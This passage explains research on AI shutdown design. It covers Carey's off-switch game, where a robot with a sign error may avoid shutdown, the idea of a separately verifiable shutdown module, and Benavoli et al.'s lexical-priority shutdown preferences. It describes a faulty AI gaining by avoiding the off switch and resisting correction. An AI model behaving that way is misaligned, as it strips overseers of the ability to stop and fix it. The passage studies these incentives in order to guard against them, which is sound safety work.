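Carey instead proposes separating shutdown from value learning. If the designers program the robot to shut down on command whatever it has inferred, the game with the sign error becomes worth playing again. The person orders the safe alternative, then orders a shutdown if the robot takes the other path. This strategy yields 1 when the code is correct and 0 when it is not, for an average of 0.9.

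The benefit disappears if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. A faulty robot expects to gain by avoiding them, and the expected value of the game becomes negative again. Rewarding the robot heavily for shutting down doesn't help, because it then achieves nothing, shutting down even when its code is correct. Compensating it with exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down works in Carey's example if avoiding the switch leaves the robot even slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the robot even slightly better off, such as by giving it spare parts from the switch.

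Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that the robot has a slight incentive to preserve, even if the robot's prior or reward function is wrong. The examples don't show how to provide that incentive. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* explains why engineers want something like it. They improve a design by testing it, understanding the problems and fixing them, and an agent that resists correction generally has an incentive to interfere with that process.

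A more recent paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), proposes giving shutdown instructions lexical priority in the agent's preferences. The agent compares its options by the instruction first and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of value in the task can outweigh an instruction to stop, so whether the agent stops no longer depends on how certain it is about the task reward.

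The preference has to depend on context, since the person wants the agent to stop only when told to. Benavoli and colleagues argue that such a preference makes an agent both useful and willing to shut down, but that it is hard to learn from data. A designer would probably have to specify it directly, and an error in the top-priority term, such as the wrong sign, could be as damaging as the one in Carey's example.
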